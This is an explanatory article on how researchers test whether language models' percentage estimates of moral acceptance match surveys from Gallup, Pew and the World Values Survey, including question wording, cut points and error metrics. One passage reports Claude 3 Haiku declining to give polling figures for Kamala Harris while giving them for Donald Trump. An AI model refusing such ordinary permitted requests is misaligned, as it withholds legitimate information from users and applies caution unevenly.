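# How accurately language models estimate the share of people who find a practice morally acceptable

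## What is a language model asked to do when it states public moral acceptance as a percentage?

Pollsters in many countries ask people whether they find practices such as divorce, euthanasia or gambling morally acceptable, and publish the answers as percentages. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will often produce such a percentage too. If a user types "What share of Americans find divorce morally acceptable?", the model might output "About 75%". Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, the American polling company's summary of its May 2026 survey, reports 74%. Both numbers estimate an acceptance share, which is the percentage of a stated population that gives the "morally acceptable" answer to a stated survey question at a stated date.

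Researchers are interested in such replies mainly because polls have become hard to run. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) cites a fall in response rates to American telephone surveys from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018. It also records an exchange much like the invented one about divorce. On 23 September 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was prompted to predict how voters would answer an exit poll question about Kamala Harris, and it replied with 42% favourable, 51% unfavourable and 7% omitting the question. That question concerns a politician rather than a moral practice, but in both cases the model has to turn a question about many people into a set of percentages.

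### Verdict, opinion and survey

A language model can make different kinds of claims about divorce. "Divorce is morally acceptable" is a moral verdict on divorce itself. "About three quarters of Americans find divorce morally acceptable" is a report of opinion, a claim about what people believe. "Gallup found in May 2026 that 74% of American adults find divorce morally acceptable" is a report of a survey, a claim about what Gallup's interviewers recorded.

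Anyone can check a claim about what a survey found by opening Gallup's tables. A claim about what Americans think is harder to check, because nobody has asked every American and surveys only give evidence about the answer. A model can get one of these claims right and the other wrong. Gallup's *Cultural Tolerance for Divorce Grows to 70%* (2008) gives a figure that a model could repeat accurately as a 2008 finding. The same figure would be a few points off as a statement about Americans in 2026.

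Percentages of public acceptance cannot confirm or refute a moral verdict. Two people who disagree completely about whether divorce is moral can agree that 74% is the correct share of people who find it acceptable. In the trend tables of Gallup (2026), 47% of respondents in 2007 called homosexual relations morally acceptable and 49% called them morally wrong. By 2010, when the question referred to "gay or lesbian relations", the figures were 52% and 43%. If majority opinion settled the moral question, the same conduct would have gone from wrong to acceptable in three years. A cultural relativist, who holds that a practice is right in a society if that society accepts it, could accept that conclusion. But inferring the verdict from the percentage then depends on relativism, which no poll can establish.

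A moral verdict and a report of public opinion are easy to confuse because survey respondents do give moral verdicts. Gallup's interviewers ask each person "whether you personally believe that in general it is morally acceptable or morally wrong". Counting several hundred of these verdicts produces a fact about Americans. A researcher who gives a model Gallup's question word for word is therefore asking for a verdict. To get a report of public opinion, the researcher has to ask about the respondents.

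Published studies do not always separate a model's own moral verdicts from its estimates of other people's. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on short moral scenarios with two kinds of prompt. One asked for the model's own verdict, a rating of "how unethical or ethical the scenario is" on a scale from −4 to 4. The other told the model to imagine that a sample of human participants had rated the scenario, and to estimate how likely participants were to choose each rating. The study compares both kinds of output with the same human answers. That is legitimate, but a match with the first prompt means that the model's verdicts resemble people's, while a match with the second means that the model describes people's verdicts correctly, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

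*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) gave models, including GPT-5, questions from the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world similar questions since 1981. The prompt requested percentages that reflected the model's "understanding of how humans may respond", which is a request to report people's opinions. The paper nevertheless treats the answers as the model's own "opinion distribution" and examines which countries they resemble. The basic prompt names no country, so answers that resemble the American figures may only show that the model assumes "humans" are Americans by default. They don't necessarily show that the model holds American opinions, if it holds any.

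Some models give no number. Parikh and colleagues found that Claude 3 Haiku often declined to give figures for Harris, saying it should avoid partisan predictions, though it did give them for Donald Trump. They conjecture that the developers' safety rules explain the refusals. This evidence comes from 2024 models and questions about an election, but it suggests that a request to report public opinion can trigger caution that developers intended for something else. Refusals also mean that a comparison of models with surveys covers only the questions the models answered.

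### Where the number comes from

Developers train a language model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, and usually train it further to give useful answers. When a user or researcher gives the model some text, called a prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. The model produces a reply of "75%" the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in the process requires it to consult a poll.

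Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt produces nearly the same reply on every run. At temperature 1 it draws tokens at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigned. Dillion and colleagues used 0 when they wanted a model's single best estimate and 1 when they wanted its replies to vary.

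A model can produce a good figure by recalling a published poll. Gallup has asked Americans its list of moral questions every year since 2001, and other outlets repeat the results. Baptist Standard's *Gallup poll reveals Americans' views on moral issues* (2025), for example, reports that 75% find divorce morally acceptable. A model can recall only results published before its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2025 could have learned the 75% from that article, but not the 74% that Gallup found in May 2026.

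A model may also infer a figure from other text about a society. Parikh and colleagues explain that news articles, social media posts and opinion pieces express what people think, so a model trained on them may pick up patterns of public sentiment even where no pollster has asked the question. Text about American family life, divorce law and church doctrine would suggest that most Americans accept divorce, but it would be much harder to infer from it that the share is 74% rather than 64%. People who write a great deal in public are also not a random sample of the population.

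The software around a model may let it search the web when the user asks. The training cutoff then matters less, and the quality of the reply depends on which page the search finds and whether the model reads it correctly. A search in October 2026 that found the Baptist Standard article would give a real Gallup figure that was a year out of date. Parikh and colleagues examined several models with and without internet access.

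The reply seldom shows which of these happened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer about Harris mentions "current polling trends", but a model can produce that phrase without having looked anything up. Researchers therefore compare the model's training cutoff with the date the survey results were published. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which has a training cutoff of October 2023, on a large American political survey published in March 2023. The paper acknowledges that summaries of the survey's results may have been in the training data. Dillion and colleagues used an international survey of family values whose combined data appeared in August 2025, after the cutoffs of the two models they tested on it. Those models could not have recalled the combined data set, but they could have recalled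 earlier surveys with similar questions.

### Four ways to get a population figure out of a model

The most obvious method is the direct estimate, in which the prompt asks for the percentage and the model writes it in its answer. If a question has several answer options, the model can give a percentage for each, and researchers call the full set a "verbalized distribution". Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) give an example in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*: 25% for option A, 20% for B, 45% for C and 10% for D.

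In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the model the survey question many times, as if it were a respondent, and counts the answers. For the family values survey, Dillion and colleagues told the model to answer as one randomly selected participant from, say, a sample of 882 Australians, and ran each question 500 times at temperature 1. Meister and colleagues used a variant that needs fewer queries, in which the model writes 30 such answers in a single reply.

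In persona prompting, the researcher tells the model to answer as a person with given demographic traits, then adds up the answers over many such personas. Some papers call this approach "silicon sampling". Dillion and colleagues took 500 real participants from each country and gave the model their sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and type of residence.

The last method uses token probabilities, so the researcher doesn't have to count answers. For example, the options might be "A" for morally acceptable and "B" for morally wrong. If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.9 as its next token and "B" 0.1, the researcher reads this as an acceptance share of 90%. This method requires access to the probabilities, which not every company provides.

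These methods overlap. If the model answers with a single token without reasoning first, each run at temperature 1 is a draw from the token probabilities, so the answer frequencies approach those probabilities as the number of runs grows. Gong and colleagues combined personas with repetition. They described 20 groups by race, gender and ideology, asked GPT-4o-mini to answer as a member of each group, and repeated each request 20 times. This took 33,600 requests for 84 questions, while asking for a direct estimate for each group and question takes 1,680.

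Only the direct estimate asks the model for a claim about the population. In the other three methods, the model picks an answer or assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and the researcher converts these into a percentage. The claim that 90% of Americans accept a practice is then the researcher's, and it assumes that variation in the model's output reflects disagreement among people. Some studies that use token probabilities do not produce a share. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) takes practices such as divorce and compares the probability a model gives to a statement that the practice is morally justifiable with the probability it gives to the opposite statement. A researcher can correlate the resulting score with survey answers across countries, but cannot read it as a percentage of people.

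### What stands on the survey's side

A survey figure is also an estimate. For its May 2026 poll, Gallup interviewed 1,001 adults by telephone, dialling numbers at random. A small random sample can represent a population of hundreds of millions because chance decides who is in it, rather than the pollster's convenience or the respondent's eagerness.

Some groups answer the telephone more than others, and pollsters correct for this by weighting. If women make up 51% of adults but only 40% of a sample, the pollster counts each woman's answer 51/40, or about 1.3, times and each man's answer about 0.8 times. Gallup weights by age, race, education, region and party identification, among other traits.

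Even a perfectly random sample differs from the population by luck. The margin of error is the range around a survey figure that allows for this, usually at 95% confidence, which means that about 95 of 100 such samples would give a range that contains the true figure. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a proportion p give a certain answer, it is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

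Gallup puts each moral question to about 750 people. For a sample that size, the formula gives a margin of error of at most 3.6 percentage points, reached when p is 0.5. Gallup's published margin for these questions is 5 points because it also accounts for the precision lost through weighting. A result of 74% acceptance for divorce is therefore compatible with a true figure anywhere from 69% to 79%, so the survey cannot show that a model's answer of 75% is wrong about public opinion. Gallup also warns that question wording and practical difficulties can add errors that the margin does not cover.

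The acceptance share is one figure in a response distribution, which gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer. For gay or lesbian relations in 2026, Gallup's distribution was 62% morally acceptable, 33% morally wrong, 1% "depends on the situation", 1% "not a moral issue" and 3% no opinion. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) uses two surveys with different answer options. A 2013 Pew Research Center survey offered "not a moral issue" as a regular answer, while Gallup records it only if a respondent volunteers it. The World Values Survey uses a scale from "never justifiable" to "always justifiable", so it has no "acceptable" answer to count.

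### Error, and knowledge of error

Comparing a model's estimate with a survey's figure shows how large the model's error is. One accurate estimate about divorce is little evidence of general accuracy, because the model may have memorised the figure or guessed correctly by luck. The comparison therefore has to cover many practices, populations and dates.

A user who asks about a practice that no pollster has covered can't check the reply against a survey, so they need to know how far to trust it. A model can give a range or a statement of confidence along with its figure. Dillion and colleagues asked for confidence on a scale from 1 to 7, and separately asked how much people's answers would vary. Confidence in an estimate is different from the spread of opinion. If Americans split evenly over a practice, the spread is as wide as it can be on a yes-or-no question, yet a model's estimate of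 50% might be very well supported. Its estimate might also be very uncertain for a practice that nearly everyone condemns. Studies can lose information about uncertainty when they process the replies. For example, where a model gave a range, Parikh and colleagues took the midpoint, which discards whatever the width of the range expressed. Evaluating these estimates therefore means measuring the error and also checking whether a model's stated confidence or range reliably indicates how large that error is.

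## Which survey figure counts as the right answer?

Researchers have to decide which figure a model should have given before they can measure its error. The share of Americans who find divorce morally acceptable is 74% in Gallup's data, 31% or 76% in Pew's, and 39%, 60% or 84% in the World Values Survey, depending on how the researcher counts the answers. All these figures come from large surveys of American adults, and they differ mainly because the pollsters asked different questions and allowed different answers.

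### Three ways to ask

Gallup's interviewers read out the practices in random order and ask people to judge each one, regardless of whether it should be legal. They offer only two answers, "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong". The 2026 list had 20 practices, and Gallup interviewed people by landline and mobile phone, in English or Spanish, from 1 to 17 May. Arnold's (2026) news report of the poll, *Social acceptance of birth control, kids outside of marriage decreases in 2026*, gives a margin of error of 4 points, but that margin applies to questions Gallup put to the whole sample. The margin for the moral questions is 5 points.

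The question from Pew Research Center (2026) offers a third answer, "not a moral issue", alongside "morally acceptable" and "morally wrong". *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports two surveys that used it. Pew asked 3,605 adults about divorce and several other practices from 24 to 30 March 2025, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. It asked 8,937 adults about eating meat and about ending one's life with a doctor's help from 5 to 11 May 2025, with a margin of error of 1.4 points. The respondents belong to a standing panel, which Pew now recruits by writing to randomly chosen addresses. More than 95% of respondents answered online, without an interviewer. Pew's samples are larger than Gallup's, so they have less random sampling error. But the response rate is only 3% when it includes everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it, and the margin of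 error doesn't account for any differences between joiners and refusers that remain after weighting.

Respondents to the World Values Survey rate an action from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable", instead of choosing a category. The wording that King's College London prints with its British results asks whether the action can "always be justified, never be justified, or something in between". The survey runs a new round about every five years. Its seventh, from 2017 to 2022, used a mix of face-to-face interviews, telephone calls, web forms and paper questionnaires. The American part of that round had 2,596 respondents in 2017. Its margin of error is at most 1.9 points by the formula for a simple random sample, and weighting would widen it.

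"Justifiable" is also a different word from "acceptable". Someone who thinks violence justifies divorce but boredom does not might choose 5, and so might someone with no firm view.

### Divorce

In Gallup's 2026 poll, 74% called divorce acceptable and 19% called it wrong. In Pew's survey, according to Evans and Corichi, 31% called getting a divorce acceptable, 23% called it wrong, 45% called it not a moral issue and 1% gave no answer. It is therefore correct to say either that 31% of Pew's respondents called divorce acceptable or that 76% called it acceptable or not a moral issue.

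Gallup's acceptance share is probably so much higher because Pew offered a third answer, "not a moral issue." When Pew put that answer on the screen, 45% chose it, but never more than 1% of respondents volunteered it in Gallup's polls on divorce from 2001 to 2023. The percentages who call divorce wrong are close in the two surveys, so most of the people who chose "not a moral issue" for Pew would probably have said "morally acceptable" to Gallup. The survey dates cannot explain the gap, because Gallup's figure was 75% in May 2025, about a month after Pew's interviews, as Baptist Standard reported. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the third answer, though, because Gallup's respondents spoke to an interviewer and most of Pew's did not.

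If this explanation is right, Pew's "acceptable" and "not a moral issue" shares should add up to roughly Gallup's acceptance share for other practices too. The table compares the two surveys on the seven practices for which we have Gallup's May 2025 figures.

| Practice | Gallup 2025: acceptable | Pew 2025: acceptable | Pew 2025: acceptable or not a moral issue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth control | 90% | 40% | 91% |
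| Divorce | 75% | 31% | 76% |
| Gay or lesbian relations (Pew: homosexuality) | 64% | 23% | 60% |
| Gambling | 63% | 20% | 70% |
| The death penalty | 56% | 38% | 64% |
| Doctor-assisted suicide (Pew: ending one's life with a doctor's help) | 53% | 34% | 63% |
| Abortion | 49% | 21% | 52% |

Pew's acceptance share is on average 35 points below Gallup's, but the combined share differs from Gallup's by an average of only 5 points. A researcher who wants a Gallup-style figure for a practice that only Pew covers can therefore use the combined share as a rough substitute. The gap is 1 point for divorce and 10 points for ending life with a doctor's help.

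### Ending life with a doctor's help

Pew and Gallup both found opinion on doctor-assisted death almost evenly split, but their acceptance shares differ by 15 points. In Pew's survey, 34% called "patients choosing to end their lives with the help of a doctor" acceptable, 35% called it wrong and 29% said it was not a moral issue. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 49% called "doctor assisted suicide" acceptable and 45% called it wrong. A model that estimates 50% would be within 1 point of Gallup's figure, but 16 points above Pew's acceptance share and 13 points below the 63% of Pew's respondents who called it either acceptable or not a moral issue.

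Part of the difference may come from the word "suicide", which Gallup's item contains and Pew's doesn't. Only 21% of Gallup's respondents in 2026 found suicide acceptable. Gallup also asks random halves of its sample different questions about what the law should allow. It asks one half about doctors ending an incurable patient's life "by some painless means" if the patient and family request it, and the other half about doctors assisting a patient in severe pain "to commit suicide". According to Gallup's trend tables, 70% would have allowed the first practice in 2013 and 51% the second. By 2024 the figures were 71% and 66%, a gap that could be due to chance because each half-sample has a margin of error of 6 points. The questions differ in more than one word, so the 2013 gap doesn't isolate the effect of "suicide", but it shows that two descriptions of similar acts can produce figures 19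 points apart in a single poll.

In the same 2024 poll, 66% or 71% of respondents supported legally allowing doctors to help patients die, depending on how the practice was described. Only 53% called doctor-assisted suicide morally acceptable. An estimate of moral acceptance that matched support for legalisation would be more than ten points too high.

The World Values Survey's item is "euthanasia", which the British version explains as "terminating the life of the incurably sick". That description covers only incurable illness and omits the patient's own choice, which is central to Pew's wording. King's College London reports that 47% of the British public in 2022 considered euthanasia justifiable. This is close to Gallup's 49%, but the population, year, practice and scale all differ, so neither figure can be used to check the other.

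### Eating meat

Of the three surveys, only Pew's includes a question about eating meat. The closest items on Gallup's 2026 list are wearing animal fur (which 57% find acceptable), medical testing on animals (45%) and cloning animals (27%). The World Values Survey's list has no item about animals, at least in the 2010–2012 version reproduced by EMERGE, an online catalogue of survey measures at the University of California San Diego. That version includes cheating on taxes, taking bribes, divorce, euthanasia and violence against other people.

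Pew found that 41% of Americans call eating meat morally acceptable, 4% call it wrong and 54% say it isn't a moral issue. Evans and Corichi put the share who do not call it wrong at 96%, one point more than the rounded 41% and 54% add up to. A model's estimate that 95% of Americans find eating meat acceptable would be about right in the everyday sense, since almost nobody objects, but 54 points too high as an estimate of the share who call it morally acceptable in Pew's survey.

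Another problem with the 41% is that a higher acceptance share on Pew's question doesn't necessarily mean that people are more tolerant of the practice. It can also mean that more of them see it as a moral issue. Among adults under 30, 50% call eating meat acceptable and 7% call it wrong, compared with 36% and 2% of those aged 65 and over. Younger people are more likely to give either answer because fewer of them (43% against 61%) say that eating meat isn't a moral issue.

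Pew's results on drinking alcohol show the same thing over time. Evans and Corichi list the share who call it acceptable as 31% in 2017, 21% in 2022 and 29% in 2025. The share who call it wrong barely changed, at 13%, 16% and 16%. Most of the movement was between "acceptable" and "not a moral issue". The share who call a practice wrong is probably the better target for testing a model's knowledge of public opinion on Pew's question, because it doesn't depend on which of those two answers people choose when they don't object.

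### Where acceptance begins on a ten-point scale

A researcher who wants a percentage from the World Values Survey has to choose a cut point, the lowest number on the scale that will count as acceptance. The catalogue entry of the World Values Survey (2024) for the United States shows how much depends on this choice. Of the 2,596 Americans in the 2017 file, 99 chose 1 for divorce, 640 chose 5, 239 chose 6, 305 chose 7 and 342 chose 8. Another 662 chose 9 or 10. With a cut point of 6, acceptance is

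$$\frac{239+305+342+662}{2596}\approx 60\%$$

and with a cut point of 8 it is

$$\frac{342+662}{2596}\approx 39\%$$

The table adds two other cut points and the corresponding results for Malaysia in 2018, where the World Values Survey has 1,313 respondents. The percentages come from unweighted counts, so they illustrate the method and are not precise estimates of national opinion.

| Answers that count as acceptance of divorce | United States, 2017 | Malaysia, 2018 |
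| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 and above | 84% | 56% |
| 6 and above | 60% | 39% |
| 7 and above | 50% | 19% |
| 8 and above | 39% | 13% |

A cut point of 6 has the advantage of dividing the ten numbers into equal halves. But nobody can choose the exact middle of the scale, 5.5, and many people probably treat 5 as the neutral answer. A quarter of the American respondents chose 5, and all of them count as accepting divorce if the cut point is 5 but not if it is 6. A cut point of 8 picks out people who think divorce is justifiable in nearly all cases, which is a stricter standard than Gallup's phrase "in general".

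Gallup's trend tables give a figure of 73% for 2017, which lies between the results for cut points of 5 and 6, so it doesn't establish which cut point is right. Even if one had matched it exactly, there would be no reason to expect the same cut point to work in Malaysia, where respondents may use the scale differently. The choice of cut point also affects comparisons between countries. The American share is about one and a half times the Malaysian share with a cut point of 6, and about three times with a cut point of 8.

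King's College London's British figures, such as 64% for divorce in 2022, also depend on the choice of cut point. Until the researcher states that cut point, this survey provides no single right answer against which to check a model's estimate of "the percentage who find divorce justifiable".

### Scores from −1 to +1

Many papers that compare models with surveys across countries avoid percentages and convert the answers to a score between −1 and +1. With Pew's question, "morally acceptable" counts as +1, "morally wrong" as −1 and "not a moral issue" as 0, and the score is the average over all respondents. If a is the proportion who answer "acceptable" and w the proportion who answer "wrong", the score is

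$$s = a - w$$

Pew's result for divorce gives 0.31 − 0.23 = +0.08. This puts practices and countries in order from most condemned to most accepted, but the acceptance share is no longer recoverable. Let n be the proportion who give neither answer, so that a + w + n = 1. Then

$$a = \frac{1 - n + s}{2}$$

and anyone who knows only s cannot work out a. A score of +0.08 fits an acceptance share of 54%, if everyone chose "acceptable" or "wrong". It also fits a share of 8%, if nobody chose "wrong" and the other 92% said divorce isn't a moral issue. Pew's actual 31% is one of many possibilities in between.

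Three of Pew's other results show that the problem is practical. The scores are nearly the same for being extremely rich (0.00), using marijuana (+0.01) and ending one's life with a doctor's help (−0.01). But 18% of people find being extremely rich acceptable and 18% call it wrong, compared with 24% and 23% for using marijuana and 34% and 35% for a doctor's help in dying. Even if a model predicted all three scores almost perfectly, its user would not learn from them that nearly twice as many people object to a doctor's help in dying as to great wealth.

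The score also depends on the survey. Gallup's 2026 figures for divorce give a score of 0.74 − 0.19 = +0.55, while Pew's give +0.08, although public views had hardly changed between the two surveys. The acceptance share can be nearly recovered from Gallup's score, because only about 7% of respondents gave neither answer.

Answers on the ten-point scale can be converted similarly by subtracting 5.5 and dividing by 4.5, which turns 1 into −1 and 10 into +1. The average Malaysian answer on divorce, 4.64, becomes −0.19. Again, different distributions can have the same average. A country where half the people choose 1 and half choose 10 scores 0, and so does a country where half choose 5 and half choose 6. With a cut point of 8, acceptance is 50% in the first country and zero in the second.

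### Figures that change

The right answer also depends on the survey year, even when the question stays the same. Gallup reports that acceptance of five of the 20 practices it asks about fell significantly between May 2025 and May 2026. Acceptance of having a baby outside marriage fell from 67% to 58%, of birth control from 90% to 83%, of cloning animals from 34% to 27%, of gambling from 63% to 57% and of sex between teenagers from 41% to 35%. An estimate of 67% for having a baby outside marriage would match the 2025 survey but be nine points too high for 2026.

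Some of this movement may still be luck. Two polls with margins of 5 points each have a margin of about 7 points on the difference between them, because independent margins combine as

$$\sqrt{5^2+5^2}\approx 7$$

The margin is narrower for shares near 0% or 100%, so the seven-point fall for birth control is clear. The nine-point fall for having a baby outside marriage is also clear. The six-point falls for gambling and sex between teenagers are close to the limit, although Gallup classes them as significant. With 20 practices on the list, about one would pass a 95% threshold by chance in a typical year.

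The divorce series gives an idea of the noise in a single year's poll. Acceptance rose from 59% in 2001 to a peak of 81% in 2022, but not steadily. Gallup recorded 70% in 2008, 62% in 2009 and 69% in 2010. Americans are unlikely to have turned against divorce for a single year, so the 2009 figure was probably several points too low. A test that used only that year's poll would have penalised an accurate estimate. Averaging neighbouring years reduces this risk but also blurs real changes such as those of 2026.

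Changes in survey method can also look like changes in opinion. Through 2010, Gallup described polygamy as one husband having more than one wife, and 7% found it acceptable that year. In 2011 it changed the description to a married person having more than one spouse, and the figure was 11%. We can't tell from these figures how much of the rise came from the new wording. Gallup also included party identification among the traits it used to weight its 2025 and 2026 samples, but not its 2024 sample. Because the 2025 and 2026 polls both used it, this change can't explain the latest falls, but it could affect comparisons with 2024 and earlier.

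Studies that test language models on many countries still use Pew's 2013 Global Attitudes Survey. In March 2026 Pew published a 25-country report, mentioned by Evans and Corichi, that compares what people consider immoral and tracks how some of these views have changed. Researchers who score a current model against the 2013 answers should ask it explicitly about 2013. Otherwise a model that correctly describes today's opinion will be marked wrong wherever opinion has changed. For the United States, the old and new figures also differ in method, because Pew conducted its 2013 interviews by telephone. Pew mentions the 2013 survey in a footnote to its 2025 results and leaves it out of the trend tables.

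### What the question has to specify

A researcher can mark an estimate wrong only if the question specifies the population, the date, the description of the practice, the answer options and the rule for turning answers into a percentage. "What share of Americans find divorce morally acceptable?" specifies only the population and the practice, both loosely. A complete version is "What percentage of American adults interviewed by telephone in May 2026 called divorce 'morally acceptable' when the only other option was 'morally wrong'?" The right answer is 74%. For the World Values Survey, a complete question is "What percentage of adults in Malaysia in 2018 chose 6 or higher for divorce on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable)?" The answer, calculated from the raw data, is 39%.

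Chatbot users will rarely write questions like these, so a study of everyday use has to decide how to treat the short version. For divorce, an estimate near 75% is easy to defend because it agrees with both Gallup's acceptance share and the share of Pew respondents who did not object. An estimate of 31% would be misleading unless the model also mentioned Pew's third answer. For ending life with a doctor's help, the surveys support figures from 34% to 63%, so a researcher who marks an estimate of 45% or 60% wrong is testing whether the model guessed which survey the researcher had in mind.

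Asking what percentage of people call a practice morally wrong removes much of this ambiguity. For the nine practices on both Gallup's 2026 list and Pew's 2025 lists, that percentage differs by 6 points on average. The largest differences are 12 points for pornography and 10 for a doctor's help in dying, so wording and method still matter, but these differences are much smaller than the gap of more than 40 points between the two acceptance shares for divorce.

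Survey figures are usually less precise for narrower populations. In Pew's May 2025 survey, the margin of error was 1.4 points for all adults, 3.2 for white evangelical Protestants and 8.3 for Jewish adults. Pew asked only half the sample about homosexuality, which left 183 Jewish respondents and a margin of 12.1 points. 36% of them called homosexuality morally acceptable. A model's estimate of 45% would be within that margin, so the survey could not show that it was wrong.

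## How is the error of an estimate measured?

For a single practice, the error is the estimate minus the survey figure. If a model estimates that 80% of Americans find divorce morally acceptable and the poll found 74%, the estimate is 6 percentage points too high. Researchers can combine the errors for a list of practices in several ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

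### Five measures for a list of practices

Suppose a model gives estimates $m_1, \dots, m_n$ for $n$ practices, and the survey figures for the same practices are $s_1, \dots, s_n$, all in percent. The mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, whatever their direction:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|m_i-s_i|$$

Signed bias keeps the direction:

$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-s_i)$$

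A positive bias means the model overstates acceptance on average. Errors in opposite directions cancel, so a model whose estimates are 20 points too high for abortion and 20 points too low for gambling has a bias of zero over those two practices.

The root mean squared error gives extra weight to large misses:

$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-s_i)^2}$$

Root-mean-square error (RMSE) gives large errors more weight than mean absolute error does. Two errors of 5 points give an RMSE of 5, while one error of 10 points and one exact estimate give an RMSE of 7.1, although the mean absolute error is 5 in both cases. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the bias (the mean error) plus the variance of the errors, so researchers can separate an overall tendency to overestimate or underestimate from variation between estimates.

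Correlation and slope describe the pattern of the estimates and ignore any constant distance from the survey. With $\bar m$ and $\bar s$ for the two averages, they are

$$r=\frac{\sum(m_i-\bar m)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum(m_i-\bar m)^2\,\sum(s_i-\bar s)^2}},\qquad b=\frac{\sum(m_i-\bar m)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sum(s_i-\bar s)^2}$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 whenever the estimates, plotted against the survey figures, lie on any rising straight line. The slope $b$ is the number of points by which the estimates rise, on average, when the survey figure rises by one point. A slope below 1 means that the model understates the differences between widely accepted and widely condemned practices.

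The table scores three invented models on four practices from Gallup's *Values and Beliefs* (2026), the full tables of the May 2026 poll.

| | Survey figure | Model that is always too high | Model that stays near the middle | Model with scattered errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Divorce | 74% | 89% | 62% | 69% |
| Gay or lesbian relations | 62% | 77% | 56% | 67% |
| The death penalty | 52% | 67% | 51% | 57% |
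| Changing one's gender | 38% | 53% | 44% | 33% |
| Mean absolute error | | 15 | 6.25 | 5 |
| Signed bias | | +15 | −3.25 | 0 |
| RMSE | | 15 | 7.4 | 5 |
| Correlation | | 1 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Slope | | 1 | 0.5 | 1.01 |

The first model's estimates correlate perfectly with the survey results but are 15 points too high for every practice. Its estimate of the share who find changing one's gender morally acceptable is 53%, a majority, while the poll found 38%. The model with scattered errors has the estimates closest to the survey but the lowest correlation of the three.

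A researcher could correct the first model by subtracting 15 points from each of its estimates. But finding the bias requires survey figures, and the correction works for an unpolled practice only if the bias is the same there. Mean absolute error and bias therefore matter most to someone who wants a percentage. Correlation is useful to someone who only wants to know which practices are more accepted than others, and it is the only one of the three measures that can be used when a study produces scores that don't translate into shares of people.

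### Questions with several answers

When a question has more than two answers, an error in the acceptance share doesn't show how the model divided everyone else. Let $p_k$ be the share of respondents who chose answer $k$ out of $K$, and $q_k$ the model's estimate of that share. The total variation distance is

$$\text{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|p_k-q_k|$$

The factor of one half is there because each misplaced respondent makes one share too large and another too small. The result is the share of respondents who would have to change their answer for the two distributions to match.

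Evans and Corichi report Pew's figures for divorce as 31% acceptable, 23% wrong, 45% not a moral issue and 1% no answer. An invented estimate of 45%, 20%, 34% and 1% differs from these shares by 14, 3, 11 and 0 points. The total variation distance is half the sum of these differences, or 28/2 = 14 points.

The earth mover's distance also counts how far each respondent has to move, which requires putting the answers in order. If $P_k$ and $Q_k$ are the running totals of the survey's and the model's shares up to answer $k$, it is

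$$\text{EMD}=\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|P_k-Q_k|$$

For divorce, the order could be "wrong", "not a moral issue", "acceptable". The 1% who gave no answer is the same in the survey and the estimate, so it does not affect the distance. The survey's running totals are 23 and 68 and the estimate's are 20 and 54, so they differ by 3 and 14, and the distance is 3 + 14 = 17. Turning the survey's distribution into the estimate's means moving 3 points one step from "wrong" to "not a moral issue" and 14 points one step from "not a moral issue" to "acceptable". Dividing by the longest possible move, which is two steps, gives a normalised distance of 8.5 points.

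A second invented estimate, with 45% acceptable, 9% wrong, 45% not a moral issue and 1% no answer, has the same total variation distance of 14 points. But its normalised earth mover's distance is also 14, because it puts all the misplaced respondents at the opposite end of the order from where they belong.

Whether a measure should take the order of the answers into account depends on the question. People who say divorce isn't a moral issue probably don't stand halfway between condemning and accepting it, so total variation distance, which ignores order, is the safer choice for Pew's answers. The answers on the World Values Survey's ten-point scale do have an order, which the normalised earth mover's distance takes into account. If every respondent chose 5 and a model put them all at 6, the total variation distance would be 100 points, its maximum, but the normalised earth mover's distance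 would be only 11.

Gong and colleagues mainly use the normalised earth mover's distance. They also report the difference between the estimated and actual average answers, and between the two standard deviations, which measure how widely the answers spread. These differences help explain a large distance. The model may have the wrong average, or it may have the right average but greatly underestimate how much people disagree.

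The choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions based on the World Values Survey to four small open models as if they were respondents. The study scored the answers by mean squared difference, with all scales rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two distributions through the logarithm of the ratio between their shares. Across the experiments, the two measures had a correlation of only 0.465. When the models reasoned before answering and the software sampled their replies at random, LLaMA 3 was closer to American respondents than EuroLLM by mean squared difference (0.059 against 0.125) but further from them by divergence (1.47 against 0.97). These models were answering for themselves, not estimating percentages, but the two measures could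 disagree in the same way about direct estimates.

### How small an error can be

A model that knew the exact state of American opinion would still miss the polls, because each poll is off by some amount of luck. A margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 standard errors, and sampling errors follow a normal distribution closely enough that their average size is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, standard errors. With a margin of 4 points, which is Gallup's for questions it puts to the full sample, the expected miss is therefore

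$$\frac{4}{1.96}\times 0.8\approx 1.6 \text{ points}$$

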